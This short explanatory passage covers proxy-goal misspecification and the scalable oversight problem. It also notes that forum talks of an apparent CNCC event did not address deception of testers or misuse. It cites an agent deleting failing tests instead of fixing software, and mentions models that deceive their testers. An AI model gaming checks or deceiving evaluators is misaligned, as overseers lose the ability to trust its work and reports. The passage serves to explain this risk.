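An agent can learn the wrong goal even when no one attacks it, because developers usually train on a measurable substitute for what they want. People can easily see the mistake when an agent deletes failing tests instead of fixing the software, but they may not notice a similar mistake if the model is much better at the task than they are. This is known as the problem of scalable oversight. No documented CNCC forum talk dealt with that problem, with models that deceive their testers, or with catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons.
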